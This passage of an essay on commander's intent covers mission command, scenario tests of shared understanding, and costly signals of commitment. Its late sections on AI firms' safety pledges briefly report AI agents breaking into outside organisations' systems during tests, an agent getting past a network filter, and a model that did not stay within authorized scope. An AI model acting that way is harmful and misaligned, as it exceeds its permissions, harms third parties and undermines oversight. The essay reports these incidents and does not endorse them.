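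The units also have to know β. If they are told only to "use your initiative," they know that they may depart from the plan but not how far, and a unit that guesses ¼ when the truth is 3 will adjust by 80% of what its evidence suggests instead of 25%. Few commanders could put a number on β, but they can describe it in words. "Arrive together, even if that means arriving late" describes a high β. "Get there as soon as you can, and don't wait for the others" describes a low one, and is close to what Dayan told his brigades.

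Letting the units talk helps most when they depend on each other most. It reduces the loss from 1.5 to 0.86 when β is 3, but only from 0.4 to 0.33 when β is ¼. Founders who worry that two teams will fail to coordinate might gain more from having the two leads speak every day than from the more detailed plan they often write for both.

The Army's advice on how tightly to control an operation follows the same pattern. *ADP 6-0* advises commanders to keep closer control when many units must act at nearly the same moment, as when they cross a river or land by helicopter under fire, and looser control when pursuing a retreating enemy. The level of control can also change within a single operation. A helicopter landing needs precise timing, but the plan needs less detail once the soldiers are on the ground.

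Similarly, the founder could set the hour when the hospital switches to the new records, since it would be dangerous for half the wards to use the old ones while the other half use the new. The founder could then let each ward's trainer decide how to teach the nurses.

The model assumes that its units care equally about the whole force, that each reads its own ground correctly, and that they differ only in timing. A real subordinate may take a different kind of action altogether.

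### What subordinates need before they can use freedom

*ADP 6-0* names seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A commander can write only two of them, the intent and the orders. Most of the others have to exist before the written text will work.

To add competence to the model, suppose a unit's estimate of its best time is the true value plus an error that is typically just as large. If β is 1, the unit should now move only a quarter of the way from the planned time to its estimate, instead of half. If both units trust their estimates completely, they lose 6σ² on average, three times as much as if they had kept to the plan. Competent units would lose no more with complete freedom than under the plan. A founder can therefore be justified in giving an experienced team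 more freedom than a new one, even if it looks unfair.

Commanders give less freedom to subordinates whose judgement they doubt, and subordinates who doubt their commander don't use the freedom they have. The Army's manual says that subordinates take more initiative if they believe their commander will accept and support the outcome of their decisions. An officer who expects to be blamed if departing from the plan goes badly, but not if following it does, will follow the plan. Shattuck's main complaint about the 1993 definition is that the Army borrowed the German statement without the trust and personal knowledge that had made it work. German commanders knew their subordinates well enough to give some of them more latitude than others. The 2019 manual does include trust among its principles, though it says there are few shortcuts to building it.

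Readers also have to understand the words in the same way. A battalion commander who orders a company to "delay" the enemy may mean it in a technical sense, and Shattuck found officers in the same battalion who disagreed about such terms without knowing it. Armies reduce this problem through their common doctrine, which also lets soldiers who have never met begin with some trust in each other. A software firm that has hired forty people from thirty employers has no such shared training, so its founder may need to write a slightly longer intent than a general would, with fewer technical terms.

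Slim faced a harder version of this problem in Burma. His army included British, Gurkha, Burmese, African, American and Chinese troops, and after a string of defeats many believed that the Japanese could not be beaten. As Irion and Callison describe it, he gave the whole army three priorities and explained to soldiers how their work contributed to them. He also spoke to his subordinate commanders in their own languages, using an interpreter where he had to. He started with small patrols and limited objectives, so that the soldiers gained confidence in moving and fighting in the jungle before attempting anything larger. Slim's army had also gained better supplies, and we can't tell from one victorious campaign which change mattered. But starting small is sensible for any leader who wants to delegate and isn't sure that people are ready, because early mistakes do less damage.

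### Whether armies practise what they teach

Many American officers say that their army teaches mission command and then behaves differently. In the U.S. Army article *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then in charge of Army training and doctrine, acknowledged that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The article blames mandatory training in particular, which over the years took away junior leaders' opportunities to lead. Student research projects mentioned in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, identified excessive bureaucracy at home bases as another obstacle. Townsend and two other officers wrote in 2019 that this bureaucracy often conflicted with the doctrine.

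Finney and Klug, who edited their collection for the Army's press, also thought that the force as a whole did not fully understand or practise mission command. Patterson had already found critics making the same complaint in the 1980s. They said generals were still supervising too closely because they hadn't grasped what a statement of intent was for.

Others reply that armies do practise mission command when it matters most. In his foreword, Brown wrote that leaders had shown it consistently in more than a decade of combat, but that it was less apparent in training and on home bases. He left open whether the stories of excessive control were "myth or reality". General David Perkins, who commanded a brigade in the invasion of Iraq in 2003, has credited the success of its armoured raids into Baghdad to senior commanders who gave a clear intent and trusted their subordinates. His account is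 good evidence of the orders he received, but weaker evidence that they caused the success, because people who have won often remember their superiors as wise and no comparable brigade made the same raids under tight control.

The defence also has a weak point, because soldiers can hardly learn to use freedom in war if they never have any in peacetime. The Army's own manual says commanders must use mission command at home and in training to prepare to use it in battle.

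A better defence of close control is that it is sometimes right. Under the model, subordinates should have little freedom when units depend heavily on each other or when the subordinates are still inexperienced. Peacetime bases also have safety rules and legal limits that a junior officer shouldn't waive. A commander who says openly that an exercise will follow the plan isn't being hypocritical. A commander who announces freedom and then overrules every use of it gives soldiers better reason to call mission command insincere, because they can no longer tell which departures from the plan are safe.

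New technology may make that more common. Berntsen and colleagues scored the doctrines, technologies and operations of American forces between 1989 and 1993 by whether they helped or hindered mission command. Equipment that soldiers used themselves, such as satellite navigation and night vision, mostly helped. Systems that gave senior commanders a nearly live picture of the enemy tended to reduce trust between levels. The scores are the researchers' own judgements on a three-point scale, so they are not strong evidence, but they agree with Patterson's account of the helicopters. A commander who can see more is likely to interfere more, even though the officer on the spot may still know things that no sensor shows.

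Townsend, Brown and the others are reporting impressions, which may exaggerate the problem or miss it. A founder can check more directly in the firm's own messages. Suppose the founder lists the last twenty decisions that employees either referred to a superior or made themselves and then saw reversed. If the written intent would have allowed the employee's choice in fifteen of them, employees have much less freedom in practice than on paper. The founder can then leave such decisions to them, or rewrite the statement to describe the freedom they actually have.

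## Testing whether people would act as the author intended

A founder who counts reversed decisions discovers a misunderstanding only after people have acted on it. A scenario test can find it earlier. A document's author and readers separately decide what they would do in a situation the document does not address, then compare their answers. Lawrence Shattuck, an officer who taught at the U.S. Military Academy, ran this kind of test in his study of four Army battalions. He described it in Military Review (2000) and, with David Woods of Ohio State University, in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000).

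### Thirty-two decisions in four battalions

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then took a week to write their own orders and briefed him on them. The battalion commanders knew what Shattuck was studying, but the company commanders thought they were just practising writing orders.

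An investigator read the orders and invented two situations for each battalion. In one, something stopped the companies from carrying out their task, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's overall goal. In the other, they finished their task easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement gave enough guidance for both. Each battalion commander first said what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on video, and the battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched his intent.

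Sixteen company commanders each responded to two situations, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%. In three of the 17, the company commander had stayed where he was, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misread the information. In another three, his decision differed substantially from his superior's, but the superior accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 of the 32 responses matched, or 34%.

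If the 32 responses were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 36 to 69% for the first figure and from 20 to 52% for the second, 34%. These intervals are too narrow because all eight responses in a battalion depend on the same commander's order and judgement. If responses within a battalion had a correlation of 0.2, the study would contain about as much information as 32 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) ≈ 13 independent responses, and the interval around 34% would run from about 15 to 61%. Even at the top of that range, the subordinate would miss the commander's intent in about four cases out of ten.

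The 34% figure probably understates how many company commanders understood the intent. The researchers removed matches made for the wrong reason, but they still counted a mismatch when an officer understood the intent and misjudged how long a move would take. A mismatch is not always a bad decision, since the battalion commander could be wrong, but it can still cause trouble because neighbouring companies may be relying on what the battalion commander led them to expect.

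### Why the answers differed

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's order, including the intent statement, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

The others generally didn't mention the intent, but their mistakes varied. One decided to move his company with too little time, so the enemy would have attacked its flank on the way. A few would not act until they had more information. Some failed to take reports about enemy units into account. Others kept to their assigned task even though a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield threatened the larger goal.

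A better intent statement might have helped the officers who kept to their task. It would have done little for the one who misjudged the time, because that officer needed to know more about tactics. A founder who finds a mismatch should therefore ask how the person reasoned before rewriting the document. Telling everyone to consult the memo more often may do less than the study suggests, because officers who had understood the intent were probably more likely to mention it.

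The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not match their commanders' intent any better. With only 16 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so long service may still help a little. But a founder can't assume that the longest-serving employees know what a memo means.

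### Confirmation briefs, backbriefs and scenario tests

The company commanders had all explained their plans to their superiors before the test, but the mismatches remained. The content of such briefings makes this less surprising. In Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said*, former battalion commander Crissman describes two kinds of briefing he used in Iraq in 2007, when his task force of 850 soldiers was preparing to secure a city.

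Immediately after giving the order, the commander gathered his six subordinate commanders around a map for a confirmation brief. Each one told him what they had heard, including the purpose of the operation, their own task and what their neighbours would be doing. A confirmation brief can take just a few minutes per person, and because the six listened to each other, they could also see where they would need one another's help.

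The subordinates then went away to plan. Before the operation began, Crissman visited each one for a backbrief, in which the subordinate took him through the plan step by step and pointed out its risks and where it depended on other units.

| Check | When | What the reader explains | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation brief | Right after hearing the order | What the order says and why | Something the reader missed or misheard |
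| Backbrief | After planning, before starting | How he or she will carry out the task | A plan that won't work or doesn't fit the others |
| Scenario test | At any time while the document applies | What he or she would do when the plan no longer fits | A wrong idea of the purpose or the priorities |

Crissman reports that much of the operation didn't go as planned but that his officers still made good decisions, and he attributes this to the clear intent and the two briefings. He had nothing to compare the operation with, and he now teaches these techniques to executives.

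A backbrief can miss a misunderstanding because people can have the same plan for different reasons. Suppose two technicians on the weekend hospital installation both tell the founder that they will load the medicine lists first and the appointments on Sunday night. One thinks the lists come first because nurses need them on Monday, and the other thinks it is because they are the largest files. The founder approves both plans. If loading the appointments then slows the lists down, the first technician will stop loading the appointments and the second will carry on. The founder could have discovered this by asking each of them, at the end of the backbrief, what they would do if that happened. Shattuck and Woods also recommend using hypothetical situations to check whether people have understood.

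Asking people whether they understand is much less useful, as the technology company's survey of its own leaders showed. Sterling and Burns (2005), in *Battle Command Teams' Workload, Situational Understanding, and Shared Mental Models*, studied a simulated battle at Fort Knox. Several times during the exercise, commanders rated their understanding of the situation and picked the two greatest threats from a list of 22. At the top level, they rated their understanding at around 70% of the maximum, but their agreement about the threats was mostly between 20 and 30%.

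The gap is smaller than it looks because the researchers divided ratings on a seven-point scale by seven, so a rating in the middle of the scale appears as 57%. The teams had also never worked together and had little training. The trends are more informative. The top commanders' confidence rose slightly during the exercise, while agreement did not improve substantially.

### Running the test in an office

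Shattuck turned his study into a training method. The unit's second-in-command invents three to five situations, separately films the commander and each subordinate reasoning about them, and then brings everyone together to watch the recordings. Shattuck expected dramatic improvements, but he had tested each battalion only once, so the study doesn't show whether the training works. An office can follow much the same procedure in writing.

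1. Someone other than the author, who knows the work well, writes three to five situations. In each one the plan has failed, or has succeeded early, but the document should still be enough to guide a choice. If the document answers the question outright, the test only shows whether people have read it.
2. The author writes down an answer and a reason for each situation before seeing anyone else's.
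3. The readers do the same, separately. They write what they would do and what they think the author would want.
4. The organizer removes the names, decides which answers match the author's, and checks whether the reasons match too.
5. The author and the readers meet to discuss the situations where they differed, one at a time.
6. The author revises the document, and the organizer tests it again later with new situations.

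The two questions in the third step separate misunderstanding from disagreement. If a product manager correctly predicts that the founder would refuse a clinic's request but says she would accept it herself, she has understood the memo, and a clearer one won't change her answer.

The organizer does the scoring because authors tend to score generously, as the battalion commanders did with three of their subordinates. Whitworth and Hone (2007), in *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent*, proposed that a commander read the orders written two and three levels down and mark on a line, from "minimally" to "totally", how well they conveyed the original intent. They had not yet tried this in a real command. Reading what a manager's own subordinates have written is a good idea and takes little effort, but a score based on an overall impression can easily be too generous.

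Giving the author the same situations again a few weeks later is also useful. If the author's answers have changed, readers can hardly be expected to match them.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose twelve people at the software firm have read the founder's memo, which says that the firm builds for hospitals and will not add features that only small clinics want. Each person chooses one of three options in each of four situations. Their answers match the founder's in 30 of 48 cases, or 62.5%.

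Someone who picked at random would match a third of the time. A common correction is

(share that matched − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

which gives (0.625 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.44. A score of 0 means that people did no better than guessing, and 1 means that they always matched.

However, people at the firm wouldn't just be guessing. They know its customers and have heard the founder talk, so they might have matched the founder's answers fairly often without the memo. The founder can measure what the memo added by randomly choosing who reads it first and giving the same situations to twelve people who haven't read it yet. If those twelve match in 24 of 48 answers (50%), compared with 30 for the people who read the memo, it added 12.5 percentage points, a quarter of the possible improvement. If they also match in 30, the memo added nothing, even if everyone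 who read it found it clear.

This comparison is imprecise in a small firm. With 48 answers in each group, chance can easily produce a difference of 20 points in either direction, so a gain of 12.5 points could be luck. The founder would need about 240 answers per group to detect a gain of that size reliably, or 60 people answering four situations each. The results for each situation are more useful.

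| Situation | Founder's answer | Readers who matched |
|---|---|---|
| A salesperson can visit one hospital or five clinics on the same day. | Visit the hospital | 12 of 12 |
| The records team finishes two months early. | Help with the training course for hospitals | 10 of 12 |
| One hospital wants a feature that would delay another hospital's launch. | Launch on time | 6 of 12 |
| A hospital wants appointment reminders for the small clinics it owns. | Build them | 2 of 12 |

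The third result is no surprise, because the memo doesn't rank one hospital against another. The founder can add a sentence about this or let the teams decide such cases.

Suppose that in the fourth situation, all ten readers who missed the intended answer chose to refuse the request. They applied the rule about features that only clinics want, but the founder meant that rule to depend on who signs the contract. The memo was clear to them but gave them the wrong rule, and adding one sentence would probably fix it. If the ten had split evenly between the two other options, the founder would know that the memo was unclear about this case.

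The founder should also check how often the readers agree with each other. Twelve people form 66 pairs. If ten refuse the request and two accept it, 46 pairs agree, or 70%. If they split five, five and two among three answers, only 21 pairs agree, or 32%. The ten who refuse will at least act compatibly, while the three-way split would leave some people working against each other.

Something similar happened in the Fort Knox exercise. Near the end of one day, the top commander suddenly moved from discussing the current objective to preparing for a battle two days away. His subordinates didn't notice and kept thinking about the current fight. Sterling and Burns found that the subordinates agreed unusually well with each other that afternoon, but not with him.

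When several options are acceptable, readers can instead rank them, and the organizer can score each reader by the correlation between their ranking and the author's. A reader who swaps the author's first two choices out of four scores 0.8, and one who reverses the whole order scores −1. To check whether people simply agree with anything the boss seems to say, the organizer can have them mark statements as true or false. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007) used this method in an exercise with officers from Singapore and the United States, described in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*. If ten statements are true and ten are false, a reader who marks them all true gets half right but gets every false one wrong, so he hasn't told them apart.

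### Which wording readers apply best

A scenario test can also compare two versions of a statement. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, used the ranking method to do this in a simulated law enforcement task. Some intent statements listed the specific actions the commander preferred, while others gave the values for ranking actions. When the mission changed unexpectedly, subordinates who had received the values agreed more with the commander.

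For the software firm, a preferred action might be "finish the records feature before the reports". That instruction stops being useful once a hospital refuses to sign without the reports, but "put first whatever the next hospital needs before it can sign" would still apply. The second instruction tells people what comes first, which most companies' lists of values don't.

*Commander's Intent and Distributed Collaborating Teams* reports an experiment in which teams read one of two intent statements and then played a game. Teams whose statement expressed the goal authoritatively did better on measures of teamwork. The proposed explanation is that people remember such a statement better and so form a more similar picture of the task. Better teamwork does not guarantee winning, but firm wording takes no extra effort, and an author can use it to state values as easily as actions.

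### Shared mental models

Psychologists call this similar picture a shared mental model. Members of a team have one if they understand the task, the tools and each other's roles in much the same way, so each can predict what the others will do. A confirmation brief or a good memo is one way to build it. *Teams in Small Organizations* cites studies finding that briefings by leaders and cross-training, in which people learn their teammates' jobs, also help teams develop one.

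A 2010 meta-analysis by Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus found that teams with more similar mental models generally perform better. One experiment that Sterling and Burns cite is especially relevant to documents for unforeseen cases. Michelle Marks, Stephen Zaccaro and John Mathieu had teams operate a simulated tank platoon. Teams with more similar models worked together better, and they also performed better in novel situations. *Teamwork skills, shared mental models, and performance in simulated trauma teams* found that teams performed better when members offered each other information, which the researchers took as a sign of a shared model. Their statistical model accounted for 23% of the variation in performance.

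These relations don't prove that a leader can improve a team by making its members think alike. Good teams may come to think alike because they work well together. A team can also share a mistaken model, as the ten readers who refused the hospital's request did.

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tried to build shared mental models directly. They gave leaders a pocket-sized folded card that helped them invent a situation, ask "what if" questions about it and discuss the answers. Then 166 soldiers in 49 small teams used the method for 45 to 75 minutes. Subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched their leaders' more closely afterwards, and 70% of the soldiers said they had learned something about their leader's intent.

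The experiment had no comparison group, and everyone was answering the questions for a second time. The researchers had also formed some of the teams that day, with one member acting as commander, and an hour of any conversation might have helped such a team. The interviews before the experiment are at least as useful to a founder. Many commanders already asked "what if" questions, but they tended to ask one after another without discussing why an answer did or did not fit their intent.

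A founder who holds such a discussion should wait a month and then test people with situations they haven't seen. If their decisions match the founder's only in cases like those they discussed, they have learned the founder's answers but not the reasons behind them.

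## Backing the document with decisions that cost something

A product manager can answer every question in a scenario test correctly and still ignore the founder's memo at work, because she doubts the founder will stick to hospitals once a clinic offers enough money.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it commits nobody to anything. Cheap talk can work when speaker and listener want the same thing. A player in the minimum-effort game who announces a 7 has little reason to lie, which is why announcements helped Blume and Ortmann's groups. Cheap talk persuades much less when listeners suspect the speaker has other interests, because an insincere speaker would make the same announcement as a sincere one.

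Suppose the staff think there is an even chance that the founder is serious about hospitals. A serious founder would write the memo, but so would one who only wants a tidy story for investors, so the memo leaves the chance at 50%. Then a chain of clinics offers $200,000 for features that only clinics want. The staff think a serious founder would refuse 80% of the time and an unserious one 10% of the time. If the founder refuses, the chance that the founder is serious rises to

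(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

If the founder accepts, it falls to 18%.

For the team choosing a database, following a memo that was sure to stand was worth 80 points, and following its own preference was worth 45. The team should therefore follow the memo only if it thinks the founder's choice has at least a 56% chance of standing. If serious founders stick to their choice and unserious ones don't, the memo alone doesn't give the team enough reason to follow it, but the memo and the refusal together do.

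The refusal is convincing because a founder who wasn't serious would have found it too expensive. Refusing a $2,000 contract would prove very little, and so would a large refusal that nobody heard about. The founder still has to explain the decision, because the staff might otherwise think the company refused the clinics for lack of programmers. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Corporate Intent* (2026) describes an online experiment with 1,399 Americans in which a firm cut its pollution and its chief executive explained why. Participants would pay more for the firm's shares if the stated reason was concern for the environment rather than profit, even though the dividend and the environmental benefit were the same.

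### Culture as a reputation

A leader who gains from keeping promises over many years doesn't need to make frequent dramatic sacrifices. Stanford economist David Kreps built a theory of corporate culture on this idea in *Corporate culture and economic theory* (1990). As Itoh (2016) explains the theory in *A Retrospective*, an employment contract can't cover every situation, so the employer usually decides what happens in cases nobody foresaw. Employees accept this if they trust the employer to be fair, and the employer is fair in order to keep that trust.

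Suppose the founder promises that salespeople who turn clinics away will not lose income. Each quarter, a salesperson who believes this brings the firm $10,000 after it makes up her lost commission. If the founder breaks the promise, the firm makes $25,000 that quarter, but the salesperson tells her colleagues and nobody relies on such a promise again. If the chance that the founder will still be running the firm next quarter is always d, keeping the promise is worth a total of 10,000 / (1 − d). That is $100,000 when d is 90% but only $20,000 when d is 50%, so a founder who is about to sell the firm would gain more by breaking the promise. Kreps's answer is that the reputation can belong to the firm instead of the person, which gives a founder who hopes to sell a trusted name a reason to protect it until the sale.

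Employees can punish a broken promise only if they can recognize one, which is difficult in a situation nobody foresaw. Kreps therefore saw culture as partly a principle and partly the way an organization communicates it, so that subordinates can check whether their superiors are applying it. This favours simple principles, even if they sometimes give the wrong answer. Anyone can see whether the founder has put hospitals first, but a founder could justify almost any decision with "we do what is best for our customers".

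### Advertised values and observed conduct

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) compared the values that firms advertise with what employees think of their managers in *The Value of Corporate Culture*. In 2011 they collected the values listed on the websites of S&P 500 companies. About 85% had a section on values or culture, and 70% advertised integrity or something close to it. Firms that advertised integrity were no more profitable than the others, had no higher stock market value relative to their assets, and faced class action lawsuits about as often. They did have more satisfied customers, perhaps because customers are the audience for such pages.

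The researchers then used surveys of about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 firms that had applied for a list of the best American employers. Employees rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words" from 1 to 5. The researchers adjusted for ratings of an unrelated statement, as Gartenberg and colleagues did in their study of purpose, and tried two different statements for this. The table shows how outcomes differed between firms one standard deviation apart on the statement about actions and words, roughly the gap between an average firm and one that scores higher than five-sixths of the others.

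| Outcome | Adjusted for "This is a physically safe place to work" | Adjusted for "I can be myself around here" |
|---|---|---|
| Market value relative to assets | 0.19 standard deviations higher | 0.47 standard deviations higher |
| Return on sales | No reliable difference | Higher |
| Share of workers in a union | No reliable difference | 0.24 standard deviations lower |
| Job applicants per vacancy | Slightly lower | Higher |

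Only the first row holds up well under both adjustments, so the evidence is thinner than the paper's summary suggests. A firm that is doing well also finds it easier to keep its promises, and Guiso and colleagues say that only a field experiment could show convincingly that integrity causes good results. Their study is not independent of Gartenberg and colleagues', since both used surveys of firms applying for the same list in overlapping years. Guiso and colleagues' 2015 published version reaches the same main conclusions.

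They also found that employees of publicly traded firms rated their managers' integrity 0.21 standard deviations lower than employees of similar private firms did. One explanation they give is that employees can hear what the chief executive tells shareholders, so a statement that pleases the market can undermine one made to the staff. This applies to any leader with more than one audience. A founder who tells employees "hospitals only" and tells investors that clinics are the next big opportunity should assume that both groups will hear both statements.

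For *Corporate Culture* (2017), Graham, Harvey and colleagues surveyed executives at 1,348 North American firms. They distinguished values, the ideals employees should strive for, from norms, the everyday practices that put those ideals into effect. In their example, two banks both list integrity as a value. The first promotes it with checklists meant to avoid an indictment, while staff at the second expect each other to speak up when somebody breaks their word. The two banks may behave alike on most days but will probably differ when something happens that the checklists don't cover.

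More than half of the executives (52%) said their firm's culture closely matched its stated values, but only 16% said the culture was where it should be. Graham and colleagues found that norms mattered at least as much as values for results, and that formal arrangements such as pay and promotion could strengthen a culture or work against it. Nearly a fifth of the executives said their firm's leaders worked against its culture. But the same people rated both the culture and the results, and most were senior enough to be responsible for both. Only 13% of the people on the main mailing lists replied.

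Signing a statement that someone else wrote is perhaps the weakest form of commitment. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, published a declaration that firms should serve all their stakeholders, not only their shareholders. *Do socially responsible firms walk the talk?* found no evidence that the signatories behaved accordingly, either before or after they signed, and found that they broke environmental and labour laws more often than comparable firms. Thakor (2025) points out in *Organizational Higher Purpose, Employee Effort and Firm Financial Performance* that pursuing a purpose often involves a financial sacrifice, since otherwise every firm would do it.

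### A mission can make a trade-off more expensive

In *Not Walking the Talk*, Andrassy, Burke and Stern tested whether an empty mission statement is harmless, as leaders sometimes assume. They gave employees in an experiment one of two missions, one about the company's social and environmental impact and the other about shareholder value. Employees with the first mission worked harder at the start, which fits the field evidence that a mission can raise effort. The company then had to choose between impact and profit.

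When the company put impact first, employees responded well under either mission. When it put profit first, they responded worse if the mission had been about impact. Their effort did not return to its original level even after the company reversed the decision. Both the mission and the decisions also affected whether employees intended to leave.

The result doesn't mean that a firm should adopt a dull mission to be safe, since it would give up the extra effort that a noble one brings at the start. But a founder who wants a noble mission should first identify which future decision would contradict it. If the software firm might have to take clinic work to pay salaries, the founder can write into the memo that it will do so if it has less than six months of cash. A clinic contract signed then would follow the memo. The exception has to be as prominent as the rule, which became an issue at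 one of the AI companies.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. This looked like the right kind of commitment, because computing power is expensive and OpenAI's other teams wanted it too.

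Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20%. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it, but he did not explain what had happened to the 20%.

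The pledge's wording made it hard to say how much OpenAI owed the team at that point. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and later had 500, the pledge would have been for 20 units in total, or five a year if spread evenly, but an employee who remembered it as "a fifth of our computing power" would have expected 100. Because OpenAI published no yearly schedule, a defender could say in May 2024 that it still had three years left. But OpenAI couldn't have dissolved the team and kept the pledge in any form the team would have recognized. If the pledge had named an amount for each year and someone outside the team to check it, staff would have known within months whether OpenAI was keeping it.

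### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, another AI company, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model crossed a stated capability threshold, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards in place before going further. The policy had the same purpose as a strategy memo. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped the policy would make the importance of safeguards clear to "the large and growing organization".

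Many readers understood the policy as a promise to stop. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, in *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, said it meant that Anthropic would stop building its tools if it thought it could no longer control them. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and only then. A footnote in the second version widened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then invest significantly in pressing the U.S. government to act.

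On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer implies that Anthropic will pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic clearly leads its rivals and has, or is about to have, an extremely capable model, such as one that could replace its whole research staff. The second is when every rival with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Outside those cases it would "strongly consider pausing". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added public reports on risk every three to six months and a published list of safety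 goals, which it calls nonbinding and will grade itself on.

Anthropic gives several reasons. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove they are dangerous. It also says that governments moved slowly and that one company alone may be unable to put the strictest security measures in place. Its main argument is that if one careful developer stops while the others go on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive saying more bluntly that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

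The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked whether Anthropic had broken promises or benefited from people relying on them. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter quoted an earlier description of such policies, in which developers would delay "if needed", and thought it odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". Williams and Freund, by contrast, think the old pledge was always conditional, but they fault Anthropic for letting people believe it was binding. They add that breaking the pledge would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, whereas the company will face much less outcry if it reports high risk and then justifies going ahead. They still judged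 the rewrite better than keeping a promise that Anthropic would not have followed.

I would separate Anthropic's reasons by when it learned them. It learned that the thresholds were ambiguous by trying to apply them, and a policy should be able to change for that kind of reason. But it had known from the start that rivals might not follow, as the exceptions in the earlier versions show. Competition is a poor reason to drop a pledge to pause, because it is what makes such a pledge hard to keep.

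### Pauses without a pledge

A few months after that rewrite, AI companies did stop some of their work. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its policy had not explicitly required this, so staff saw the company do more than it had promised in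 writing.

These pauses were expensive, but an uncommitted company might also have paused after its agents attacked somebody else's computers, if only for fear of lawsuits. Suppose staff think a committed company would pause in that position 90% of the time and an uncommitted one 60% of the time. If they were 50% confident that their company was committed before the pause, the pause raises their confidence only to 60%.

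A later decision by OpenAI is better evidence. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, and a less careful company could have released the model anyway. But the decision came within days of another incident, in which an agent got past a network filter during training, and after a senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also paused training and tool use for its most capable models after the September incident, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Staff will learn more from what the company requires before restarting than from the announcement.

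### Telling a broken promise from a change of mind

Leaders have to be able to revise a document. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* for making it hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. This is sensible, but employees have to judge the reasons, which usually come from someone who benefits from the change.

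When a leader breaks a promise, it helps to ask whether they could have given the same reason on the day they made it. If the founder drops hospitals because a new law stops them from buying outside software, the facts have changed. But if the reason is that clinics pay sooner, which everybody knew in January, the promise has become inconvenient.

The order of events matters too. A leader who announces a change before acting on it gives people a chance to object or leave. One who acts first and explains only after a newspaper article has broken the promise, even if the change is a good one. Anthropic published its new policy before reaching the thresholds it expected to be hardest to meet. At OpenAI, according to Fortune, the team did not get the computing power it asked for while the pledge still stood.

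Staff can also look at the direction of successive changes. Anthropic's published revisions to its policy are mixed. In October 2024 it allowed six months instead of three between comprehensive assessments. In May 2025, the month it first had to meet its stricter security standard, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that standard, arguing that the relevant threats did not require it. In April 2026 it tightened the policy by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, demand an outside review of its risk reports. Any one loosening may be justified, but if nearly all of a company's changes make its next step easier, employees should discount the explanations.

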